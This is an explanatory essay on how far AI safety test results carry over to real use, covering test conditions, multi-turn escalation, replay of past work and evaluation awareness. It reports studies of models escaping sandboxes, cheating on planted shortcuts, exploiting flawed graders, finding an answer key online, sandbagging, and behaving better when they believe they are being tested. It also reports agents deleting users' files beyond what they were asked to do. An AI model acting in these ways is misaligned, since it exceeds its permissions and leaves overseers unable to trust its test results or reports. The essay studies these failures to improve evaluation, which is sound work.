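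Gray Swan (2026) developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Both companies also contributed to the risk taxonomy that Artificial Analysis launched with its index. The taxonomy's five broad areas closely match the five that Gray Swan lists as general risks. If the taxonomy overlooks a hazard, both projects could overlook it, and a model's good results on both would be less independent than they seem. However, Gray Swan adds four catastrophic risks of its own, including loss of control.

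Even a broad average does not show whether a model scored very low on one test or was mediocre on all of them. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, which covers models from early 2026, GPT-5.2 has the highest average safe rate on standard benchmarks, at 91.59%. Most models did well on tests of refusal, but Qwen3-VL scored only 45.00% on a benchmark for social bias.

Kaur's general reason for this is that combining or rescoring results cannot add evidence, so an average shows at most as much about a hazard as the separate figures do, and usually less. An average is suitable when success in one area makes up for failure in another. For example, a company estimating the total cost of an agent's mistakes can weight each failure rate by how often the task occurs and how much a failure costs.

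If one kind of failure is unacceptable regardless of the other results, it needs its own limit. But each added limit, like each added test, makes a false alarm more likely. If there are 17 independent limits and 95% of acceptable models meet each one, 58% of acceptable models would miss at least one. A developer can reserve separate limits for the few failures that no other result could offset, and use an average to choose among the models that meet those limits.

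## Comparing the test conditions with the conditions of use

Suppose each of the 520 trials gave the invented agent a task that took a few minutes and used ordinary file commands in a single folder, with English instructions that listed the files to leave alone. The agent had no failures, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions is 0.57%. But the company wants to know how often the agent will delete the wrong files when staff use it for their own work.

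Suppose 5% of that work falls outside the tested conditions, and the company knows nothing about how the agent behaves there. In the worst case, the agent deletes something it shouldn't every time. The bound for all use is then

0.95 × 0.57% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.5%

This is nearly ten times the original figure, and more trials of the same kind would hardly reduce it. With 5,200 clean trials, the bound for the tested conditions would fall to 0.06%, but the bound for all use would still be 5.1%. The company would do far better to run 59 trials drawn at random from the untested 5% of work. If all 59 were clean, the bound on the failure rate there would be 5%, and the bound for all use would fall to about 0.8%.

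Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends that readers of AI safety evaluations ask what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, as her journal club did with biology papers. The company measured deletions during short jobs in one folder. To make a claim about staff use, it also has to assume something about how that use relates to those jobs.

### The linking assumption

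Kaur states the problem in general form. Let Q be the mix of situations in the tests and P the mix in use. A clean result puts an upper bound on the average failure rate under Q, but not under P unless an added assumption links the two. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files only when their names are in Japanese could pass any number of trials with English file names and still fail constantly in an office in Osaka.

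The stronger the linking assumption, the lower the bound the company can claim for all use. The table shows this for the 520 clean trials.

| What the company assumes about the untested 5% of work | Upper bound on the failure rate in all use |
| --- | --- |
| The agent fails no more often than in the tested conditions | 0.57% |
| It fails at most 10 times as often | 0.83% |
| It fails at most 100 times as often | 3.4% |
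| Nothing | 5.5% |

People who quote the 0.57% as the agent's failure rate in use are relying on the first row, usually without saying so. That assumption may be reasonable, but it needs justification. The best justification is that the testers drew their trials at random from real use. Another is that the difference could not matter, as when the tests ran on a Tuesday and the staff also work on Fridays. A company can also argue that its tests were harsher than real use, which would make a clean result even more reassuring. That argument works only if they were harsher in every respect that matters. A test that gives the agent very confusing instructions but access to only one folder is harder than real use in one way and easier in another.

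The company can also change the conditions of use to match the tests. If it tested the agent only in single folders, it can give the agent permission to change only single folders. This makes the agent less useful, but it removes a difference that the company would otherwise have to test or make assumptions about.

Untested conditions weaken the evidence from a pass in the same way as the grader that ignored the network drive. If a quarter of hazardous agents delete data only in those conditions, a pass lowers the probability of the hazard from 20% to only 6%, rather than 0.13%.

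### Two public prompt sets and ordinary use

Kaur measured how far two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from what people ordinarily ask. Kaur compared the test prompts with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity was based on the words two prompts share, and the other used a neural network to compare their meaning.

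Prompts from the same benchmark were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries, both in shared words (0.18 against 0.057) and in meaning (0.19 against 0.055). The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the queries, so using both does not approximate ordinary use better than using one.

These figures are weaker evidence than they may seem. Harmful requests will naturally resemble one another more than they resemble general conversation. Two prompts can also use very different words and still cause the same failure, so we cannot infer from a difference in text how much the failure rate would differ.

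Kaur also stresses that the queries represent only ordinary use. Benchmarks of harmful requests are meant to resemble attacks, so they could differ greatly from ordinary use and still be close to what real attackers write. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The comparison therefore shows that a clean AdvBench result should not be read as a failure rate for ordinary users, but it does not show how well the benchmark represents attackers.

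### Listing and ranking the differences

The company cannot test every difference between the battery and real work, so it needs to find the ones most likely to matter. It can start by listing the differences and describing how each could lead to a wrongful deletion.

| Factor | In the 520 trials | In use | How the difference could cause a wrongful deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task length | A few minutes | Up to a full day | The agent loses track of an early instruction |
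| Number of turns | One request | A long exchange | A later message seems to cancel an earlier limit |
| Tools | File commands | Also a code repository and a cloud console | One command removes many files at once |
| Permissions | One folder | Sometimes the whole server | The agent can reach files that it could not touch in the tests |
| Instructions | List the files to leave alone | Often mention no limits | The agent has to guess what it may delete |
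| Users | The people who wrote the tests | Staff who may misremember where files are | The user names the wrong folder |
| Language | English | English and some Japanese | The agent misreads a file name |

A rough calculation can then rank these differences. If a condition differs from the tests in a share w of use and could make failures k times as frequent there, it multiplies the overall failure rate by 1 + w(k − 1). Suppose the agent has access to the whole server in 20% of jobs, and the company thinks this could make wrongful deletions ten times as frequent. The overall rate would be 2.8 times as high as in the tests. If 2% of jobs involve Japanese file names and these might double the rate, the overall rate would rise by 2%. Both values of k are guesses, but the company would have to be wrong by a very large factor before language became the more urgent problem. A mistake with access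 to the whole server can also destroy much more.

Past incidents can inform these guesses. GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories while running with full access and no sandbox, which is a reason to put permissions near the top of the list. Sol removed the wrong virtual machines after failing to find the ones its user had named, so the company should include jobs in which the named folder does not exist. Test writers can easily forget this condition because they usually make sure the files are in the locations given in the instructions.

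### Longer conversations and longer tasks

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing, given a specific input. Many tests use a single message as the input, but a model that responds well to the first message in a conversation can still respond badly to the fifth. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic also recommends testing longer conversations, because people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually.

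Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to a first message, but gives one by the fifth message in 10% of escalating conversations. It will pass 10,000 single-prompt trials, which seem to put an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. A test with only 29 escalating conversations would have a 95% chance of revealing the failure.

Conversations are harder to test than single prompts because the later messages have to fit the model's replies. If the tester writes every message in advance, the third may make no sense after the model's second reply. A person or another model can adapt each message to the replies, but the result then also depends on how skilfully that person or model escalates the requests.

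Cisco, which sells security products for AI, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. For eight of them, the success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Some models were much more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks and others were less vulnerable, so a developer cannot convert a single-turn score into a multi-turn score by adding a standard correction. The lower multi-turn rates probably mean that the two tests used different attacks, because an attacker in a conversation can always begin with the single prompt that works.

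Long tasks raise a similar problem even when the user sends only one message. OpenAI notes that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If a day's work puts the agent in 50 situations where it could delete the wrong files, a bound of 0.57% per situation becomes a bound of 25% per day. This assumes that the agent is as careful in the fiftieth situation as in the first. If it gradually loses track of its instructions, the daily rate could exceed 25%, and short trials would not detect this, however many were run.

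### Choosing combinations of conditions

Testing each factor separately can miss a fault that appears only when two conditions are combined. An agent might be careful on long tasks and careful with access to the whole server, but careless on a long task with that access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every environment, so testers have to choose which ones to use.

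Take four of the factors and give each three settings. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Pairwise coverage, a method from software testing, requires only that every setting of each factor appears at least once with every setting of every other factor. Nine combinations are enough:

| Combination | Task length | Permissions | Instructions | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Minutes | One folder | List protected files | File commands |
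| 2 | Minutes | Team drive | Mention no limits | Code repository |
| 3 | Minutes | Whole server | Urge speed | Cloud console |
| 4 | Hours | One folder | Mention no limits | Cloud console |
| 5 | Hours | Team drive | Urge speed | File commands |
| 6 | Hours | Whole server | List protected files | Code repository |
| 7 | Full day | One folder | Urge speed | Code repository |
| 8 | Full day | Team drive | List protected files | Cloud console |
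| 9 | Full day | Whole server | Mention no limits | File commands |

Any two settings from different columns, such as "full day" and "cloud console", appear together in exactly one row. Four factors form six pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of settings, which makes 54 in all. Each row covers six of them, so at least nine rows are needed. The reduction in testing grows with the number of factors. The seven factors from the earlier list, with three settings each, have 2,187 combinations, but 18 well-chosen ones cover every pair of settings.

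The company ran all 520 of its original trials under combination 1. Spreading the same number of trials over all nine combinations would have covered every pair of settings and required little extra apart from longer running times.

Pairwise coverage rests on the assumption that few faults need more than two particular conditions at once. Even where that is true, one run of each combination may not be enough for an AI agent. Ordinary software usually fails every time the triggering conditions occur, so one run is enough to expose the fault, but an agent may fail in only 1% of runs under those conditions. The next table shows the chance that 520 trials would catch such an agent failing if the company spread them evenly over the nine combinations, or over a set of 27 that covers every group of three settings.

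| Settings that must occur together | Fails in 1% of such trials, 9 combinations | Fails in 1% of such trials, 27 combinations | Fails in 20% of such trials, 9 combinations | Fails in 20% of such trials, 27 combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 82% | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Two | 44% | 44% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Three | 15% | 18% | 33% | 99% |

If the agent fails often under the triggering conditions, the choice of combinations matters a lot. The nine combinations include only a third of all groups of three settings. For example, they never combine a full-day task with access to the whole server and an instruction to hurry. An agent that fails only when those three settings occur together would always pass the nine, whereas the set of 27 would almost certainly catch it.

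If the agent fails rarely, the number of trials matters much more than the choice of combinations. Suppose a fault occurs only when two particular settings are combined, and even then in only 1% of trials. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the company would have to run 299 trials under each of the nine combinations, or 2,691 in all.

Pairwise coverage is therefore too weak on its own when the hazard could plausibly depend on three or more conditions together, or when failures are rare even under the worst conditions. It also treats all combinations as equally important. The company should add the combination its staff will use most and the one that could do the most damage, even if the nine combinations already cover every pair of settings in them. No set of combinations can make up for a missing setting, so a table that stops at a full day does not cover jobs that last a week.

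### One evaluation with opposite verdicts

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that shows how much a single condition can matter. Siren tests whether an agent given a routine task stays inside a deliberately weakened sandbox when something outside would help it finish. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before release.

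Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* adds that Anthropic tested six models in 26 sandboxes without the safeguards that protect its released products. Some tasks were impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. Messages urged the agent to search everywhere or stressed that the job was urgent, but none gave it permission to leave.

Anthropic ran more than 1,700 scenarios. In an announcement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), the company says recent Claude models accessed, tried to access or looked outside the sandbox 21% to 32% of the time. The rate fell to about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. According to Clubic, those rules included stopping and telling someone if the task required access the agent did not have.

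Suppose a buyer will accept an agent only if it reaches outside in at most 5% of such scenarios. The recent models fail if the test leaves out the description of the sandbox and pass if the test includes it. A developer who ran only one version could honestly report a pass or a fail, depending on which version it was.

Which version is correct depends on the instructions the buyer's own agents will receive, so the buyer has to find out what those are. If 80% of its jobs include the description, the combined rate would be between 4% and 8%, which may or may not meet the limit. The buyer could also add the description to every job and then rely on the lower figure.

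The verdict also depends on what counts as a failure. Siren separately records misaligned use, in which the agent uses what it finds outside in a way no reasonable reading of the task allows. Even without the description, the recent models did this in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, so they would meet a 5% limit on misuse. Claude Mythos 5, an older model, would fail by either measure. It misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios and still reached outside in nearly a quarter of them when the instructions stated the rules.

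None of these percentages is a rate for real use, and *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic says so too. Every scenario contains a weak sandbox and a temptation, and most real jobs probably have neither. To estimate how often an agent would leave its sandbox in practice, the buyer would also need to know how often those conditions occur together. Models may also recognise artificial conditions, which is another difference between the test and real use.

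### Replaying past work

Testers can reuse real conditions instead of inventing them. In the method behind the estimate of Sol's harassment rate, the new model rewrites the final replies in past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how accurate this method is by comparing the predicted rates with those after release.

OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It recorded predictions in advance for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Across the models it studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the estimate would typically be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

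Where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more after a release, replaying conversations predicted both the direction of the change and the new rate better than OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts did. It also did better than assuming that the old model's rate would continue. This supports testing under representative conditions when the aim is to estimate a rate. Difficult prompts are still needed to find rare, severe failures.

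Replay replaces one linking assumption with two that are easier to check. The first is that the replay is faithful, meaning the model behaves as it would have in the original setting. OpenAI checks this by replaying conversations with the same model that took part in them and comparing the rates. The second is that future users will ask for similar things. OpenAI found that most of its large errors came from unfaithful replays, which is encouraging because improving a simulation is easier than predicting what users will do.

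Agents are harder to replay than conversations. Once the new agent runs a command that the old one did not, the recorded responses no longer apply. Letting the new agent act on live systems would be dangerous, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a simulation of GPT-5.5 based on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, this model had a copy of the code, a database of earlier commands and responses, and read-only access to other sources. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones.

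Outside auditors usually have no access to a developer's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public conversations could be used instead. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. An auditor could use predictions with that much error for common faults, but not for a decision that depended on a factor of two.

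OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI also replays only one reply per conversation, so the method might miss a problem that would have developed over the next ten messages. Past conversations also cannot include requests that people will make only because the new model can do more.

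The invented company has no record of its agent at work, but its staff have tidied their own files for years. It could choose 520 of those past jobs at random and have the agent redo them on copies of the files. About 26 would come from the 5% of work that the original battery left out. If the copies were faithful and the agent deleted nothing it shouldn't, the 0.57% bound would apply to past work as a whole. If 2% of next year's jobs are of a new kind, the bound for next year rises to 2.6%, which allows for a wrong deletion in every one of the new jobs.

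These bounds apply to the average failure rate across the whole company. If one department's jobs all belong to the 5% that the original battery left out, only about 26 of the replayed trials resemble its work, and the upper bound on the agent's failure rate in that department is 11%.

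## Checking whether being tested changed the behaviour

Replaying 520 past jobs on copies of the files makes the company's test resemble real work, but the agent may still be able to tell a copy from the original. For example, every file might have the same creation date, or no colleague might ever answer a question. If the agent takes more care in folders that look staged, a clean result shows only how it behaves in such folders.

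Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by being tested or observed. It can occur even when the test task is identical to a real one, because signs of a test are enough to change the behaviour. A separate problem is an unrepresentative test, where the tasks differ from real work in some way that matters, such as length or permissions, but the system would behave the same way if it met them in real use.

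*A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of a test that is unrepresentative even though being tested did not change the model's behaviour. A model designs a company's security infrastructure in a test so realistic that it takes the work for a real job. The developer then gives the model a different role in cybersecurity, where it behaves differently, so the test result does not carry over.

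### Blood pressure in the clinic and diesel cars on the road

European guidelines define high blood pressure as a clinic reading of at least 140/90 millimetres of mercury. In some patients the visit itself raises the pressure, which doctors call white-coat hypertension. In masked hypertension, the opposite and more dangerous error, a patient has a normal reading in the clinic but a 24-hour average of 130/80 or more.

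The *2018 ESC/ESH Guidelines for the management of arterial hypertension* estimate that about 15% of patients with a normal clinic reading have masked hypertension. *Incidence of cardiovascular events in white-coat, masked and sustained hypertension versus true normotension* (Fagard and Cornelissen, 2007) combined several studies and found that these patients had about twice the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events as people whose blood pressure was normal both in and out of the clinic.

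Masked hypertension, in which blood pressure is normal in the clinic but high elsewhere, sometimes occurs because the clinic test doesn't represent the patient's usual day. A patient may smoke and work under stress all day, but sit quietly for five minutes before a nurse takes the reading. Doctors can find these patients without knowing why the clinic reading was normal, by having them wear a cuff that inflates every 15 to 30 minutes for a day and a night.

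Volkswagen engineers made some diesel cars behave differently under test on purpose. American regulators certify a car by running it on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in nearly half a million of the company's cars detected this test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. The software ran the full emission controls during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs.

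Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference a year earlier by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), gives emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit for one Volkswagen model and 5 to 20 times for another, although both had met the limit in the laboratory.

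Hills and heavy traffic also raise emissions, so the road measurements did not prove that the cars detected the test. California's regulator went back to the laboratory and ran one part of the standard schedule repeatedly. Emissions rose as the run went on, and road conditions could not explain the increase. Volkswagen then admitted that it had installed the software.

Reactivity requires only that the system can detect some difference between the test and ordinary use, and that its behaviour depends on that difference. A car can meet both conditions without any awareness of being tested.

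### Six models that heeded fewer warnings in the test

AI researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether the model states this or only represents it internally. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so awareness alone is not reactivity, which is a change in behaviour caused by being tested.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared six models' success rates in a safety test with their rates in real situations that call for a comparable decision. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether models respect warnings, and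 that the real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Taking the test score as the rate in real use would therefore have overstated the hazard from these models, whereas Volkswagen's test results understated the hazard from its cars.

Infobae reports that the models' written reasoning identified the situation as an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and wrongly did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Success varied with the purpose the reasoning gave for the test. Attempts that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that identified it as a test of resisting prompt injection succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 46.1% overall. A model on guard against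 planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it, which would explain the low rate.

These percentages do not show that the guess caused the result, because a plainly worded warning might make the test's purpose easier to guess and also be easier to heed. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an intervention study that varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success substantially, in opposite directions.

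The first of these results is weaker than it looks. Each of the six models already wrote that it was under evaluation in more than half of the test cases, so the extra sentence often added no information. The intervention also took place inside the test, so it shows that a stated objective can change a test score, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between test and real use comes from wrong guesses. Hsu and Arnesen claim only that awareness of the objective may explain the gap.

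Infobae reports that the researchers call their matching of test cases with real ones approximate, which further limits the comparison. Suppose a model heeds 80% of clear warnings and 40% of obscure ones, both in the test and in real use. If a quarter of the warnings are clear in the test and three quarters are clear in real use, the model will heed 50% of warnings in the test and 70% in real use. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of warnings, because being tested did not change the model's behaviour.

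Even so, the test was useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production, although the small number of models limits how much we can conclude.

### Studies in which signs of a test improved behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied covert behaviour, meaning misconduct that a model hides. Apollo's Hobbhahn reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of the test increased this behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. This is good evidence that awareness affects the behaviour, because the researchers changed the awareness itself rather than comparing two sets of tasks that might differ in other ways.

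The same project trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). The training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues conclude in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) that this awareness produced at least part of the measured improvement, so the tests cannot establish that the improvement would last in real use.

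Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with a planted shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

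The experiment used a single environment, and its author calls the work very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result does not separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of recognising its objective.

Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, so it looked much more honest. But when Fable 5.2 was given an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have flaws, it exploited them. When no temptation to cheat had been planted, peralice thought that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

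These results can be reconciled with those of Hsu and Arnesen if models tend to do what they think the tester wants. When a model suspects a test, it is fairly obvious that it should not cheat or hide anything. It is less obvious how it should respond to a warning that could be genuine or part of an attack, so it may choose wrongly.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this explanation with experiments on the model Qwen3-32B. The model's rate of complying with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

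In an extreme case, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the resulting model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but would help if the prompt said that the work would be graded and the model could see a grader in its environment. For this model, a test that was obviously a test would have made the hazard look worse than it was in ordinary conversation.

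In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in smaller models that anyone can download. They gave 200 harmful requests to 35 models and added different framings. The table shows how often the models complied on average.

| What the prompt added to the harmful request | Average compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
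| The situation is real | 12.2% |

The models became more careful when told about a grader, but also when told that the situation was real. Nayan and colleagues say that benchmark results make models look safer than they are in real use. These averages do not support that as a general rule, but they do not refute it either, because a model in real use is rarely told that the situation is real, and might take such a statement as a sign of a test.

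The effect of framing varied widely between models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing had a statistically significant effect. Grading the answers by keyword search instead of with a language model showed only one significant effect. A company that relied on keyword search could easily have concluded that framing made no difference.

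How much being tested changes a model's behaviour also depends on the hazard. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rules more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The size of the increase also varied with the value at stake, but each value came with a differently worded rule, so some of that variation may be due to wording.

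The direction of the error varies too much for any standard correction to turn a test score into a rate for real use, so a developer has to measure the error for the particular model, hazard and test.

### Recognition that a model does not state

Researchers can count how often a model writes that it is in a test, but this misses cases where the model recognises the test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, but those models may still have recognised the tests.

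Anthropic has used a natural language autoencoder, a tool for interpreting a model's internal activity, to look for cases where a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

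By comparison, in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 stated that it was being tested. The internal figures come from other tests, so subtracting 9% from them would not show how often the model recognised a test without saying so.

Newer models show more signs of recognising that they are being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity during audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge gave a score of 6 or higher to 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

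These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post whose main complaint is that Anthropic said little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This omission is serious because the 43% figure doesn't show whether the audits understate or overstate the hazard. They understate it if awareness made Mythos 5.2 more cautious, and overstate it if the model became careless because nothing seemed to be at stake.

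Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also warns of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test of dangerous abilities.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a simple measure of reactivity. Choose a behaviour that a grader can score, such as the share of runs in which a model acts covertly. Let P(test) be the expected score when a task comes in a setting that looks like a test, and let P(use) be the expected score when the same task comes in a setting that looks like ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential, or ED, is the difference:

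ED = P(test) − P(use)

For an unwanted behaviour, a negative ED means that the test understates the problem. An auditor can measure ED without knowing whether the model recognised the test, because the definition does not involve awareness. But the tasks and the grading must be the same in both settings. If the grader is stricter with test transcripts, the difference will partly reflect the grading.

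An average over both settings cannot reveal the differential. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models, to which we can give the task of heeding warnings:

| Model | Warnings heeded in test-like settings | Warnings heeded in settings like ordinary use | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model A ignores every warning in use, but both models have the same average of 50%. More runs would make that estimate more precise but would not distinguish the two models. Many published scores are even less informative because they include only runs in test-like settings.

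Their worked example concerns a model that schemes in 5% of test runs. The developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%, and the test seems to leave a comfortable margin. Now suppose that the ED is −20 percentage points. Rearranging the definition gives

P(use) = P(test) − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The rate in use is two and a half times the limit. The test result is 5 points below the limit, so the claim would fail if the test suppressed the behaviour by more than 5 points. A developer who wants to rely on the 5% test result therefore needs evidence that the suppression is no more than that.

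The −20 points are an assumed value that nobody has measured for a real model's scheming rate. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard the work by OpenAI and Apollo as the clearest public evidence of this pattern, but even from that work they cannot tell whether the rate in use would exceed a given limit. Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested makes the test more like ordinary use in only one respect.

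Some claims still hold when the ED is nonzero. If a model does something dangerous in a test, the test still shows that it can do so under those conditions. An estimate of how often it does so in use becomes weaker, and a claim that this rate is below a limit may be false. If the auditor knows that the test makes the unwanted behaviour more common, the test rate can still serve as an upper bound on the rate in use.

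Recognising a test can also affect a model's score for ability. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised questions from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found the answer key online and used it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the result still shows what the model can do in those conditions, but not how well it would research an ordinary user's question, which has no answer key.

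### Measuring the direction

The most direct check is to match test cases with real ones, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and compare the results. The road measurements of cars and the day-long blood pressure readings of patients served the same purpose. Real cases never match test cases exactly, so the company should record how they differ in difficulty, tools and permissions. The same grader should score both without knowing which is which.

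When failures are rare, the comparison needs many cases. Telling a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate takes thousands of cases of each kind, as in Kaur's comparison of two models. The company must also allow failures to happen in real use. It could limit the damage by keeping a hidden backup of everything the agent deletes, but if the agent discovered the backup, that could also change its behaviour.

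OpenAI considers models less likely to recognise a test when it is built from real conversations. But if the test simulates the tools used in the original work, their outputs can contradict one another and reveal that the work is not real. OpenAI also warns that one generation of models may find an environment realistic while the next easily sees that it is artificial. The company therefore has to check again whether each new model recognises the test, even if the test has not changed.

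The company could also vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same. It could replace uniform file dates with realistic ones, remove the word "test" from folder names, or have a colleague answer questions. If wrongful deletions become more common when a sign disappears, the agent was reacting to that sign. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend first asking people to sort test cases from real ones, which can reveal signs that the test writers overlooked. If people can't tell the cases apart, that is only weak reassurance, because a model may detect differences that people do not.

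Removing one sign of a test at a time can give a false negative. Suppose an agent becomes more careful if it sees either uniform dates or a folder named "test". Changing only one has no effect because the other is still there. The company would conclude that neither matters, even though changing both would have made the agent less careful. With ten possible signs there are 1,024 combinations, so the company will usually have to remove them all at once and then restore them a few at a time.

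A model may also react to the format of a test rather than to the fact of being tested. Nayan and colleagues asked models to tell test prompts from real ones. When they separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, several models that had done well did about as well as guessing. Those models had apparently learned what benchmark questions look like. The company should therefore try real jobs written in the style of its tests and test jobs written in the style of its staff.

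Adding realistic details may also be the wrong way to make a model less aware that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. For example, lifelike file names help little if the task is to free space on an almost empty disk.

Telling the agent what the test measures lets the company separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of guessing its purpose. The company could run the same 130 jobs four times: telling the agent nothing, telling it that this is a test, telling it the true objective, and telling it a false objective such as speed. If the number of wrongful deletions differs between versions, the score depends partly on what the agent thinks the company is measuring.

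Telling an agent the objective shows how it responds to a stated objective, which may differ from how it responds to its own guess. An agent might follow a stated objective but never consider what the objective is unless told. It might also disbelieve the statement. If it has already worked out the true objective, stating it will change nothing, even though the guess is affecting every result.

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can separate the trials in which the model seems to recognise a test from the others. If signs of recognition appear in 208 of the company's 520 clean trials, counting only the other 312 raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to 0.96%. The increase is modest, but the new bound relies on the signal detecting every case of recognition. The 208 discarded trials may also be the ones with the strongest temptations, which are often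 the easiest to recognise. In that case, the remaining 312 would be a milder test than the original 520.

Internal signals also show only that the model contains the information, which it may not use. In some of Nayan and colleagues' experiments, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity) still separated test prompts from real ones almost perfectly after the researchers reworded the prompts, even though the model's own answers were worse than guessing.

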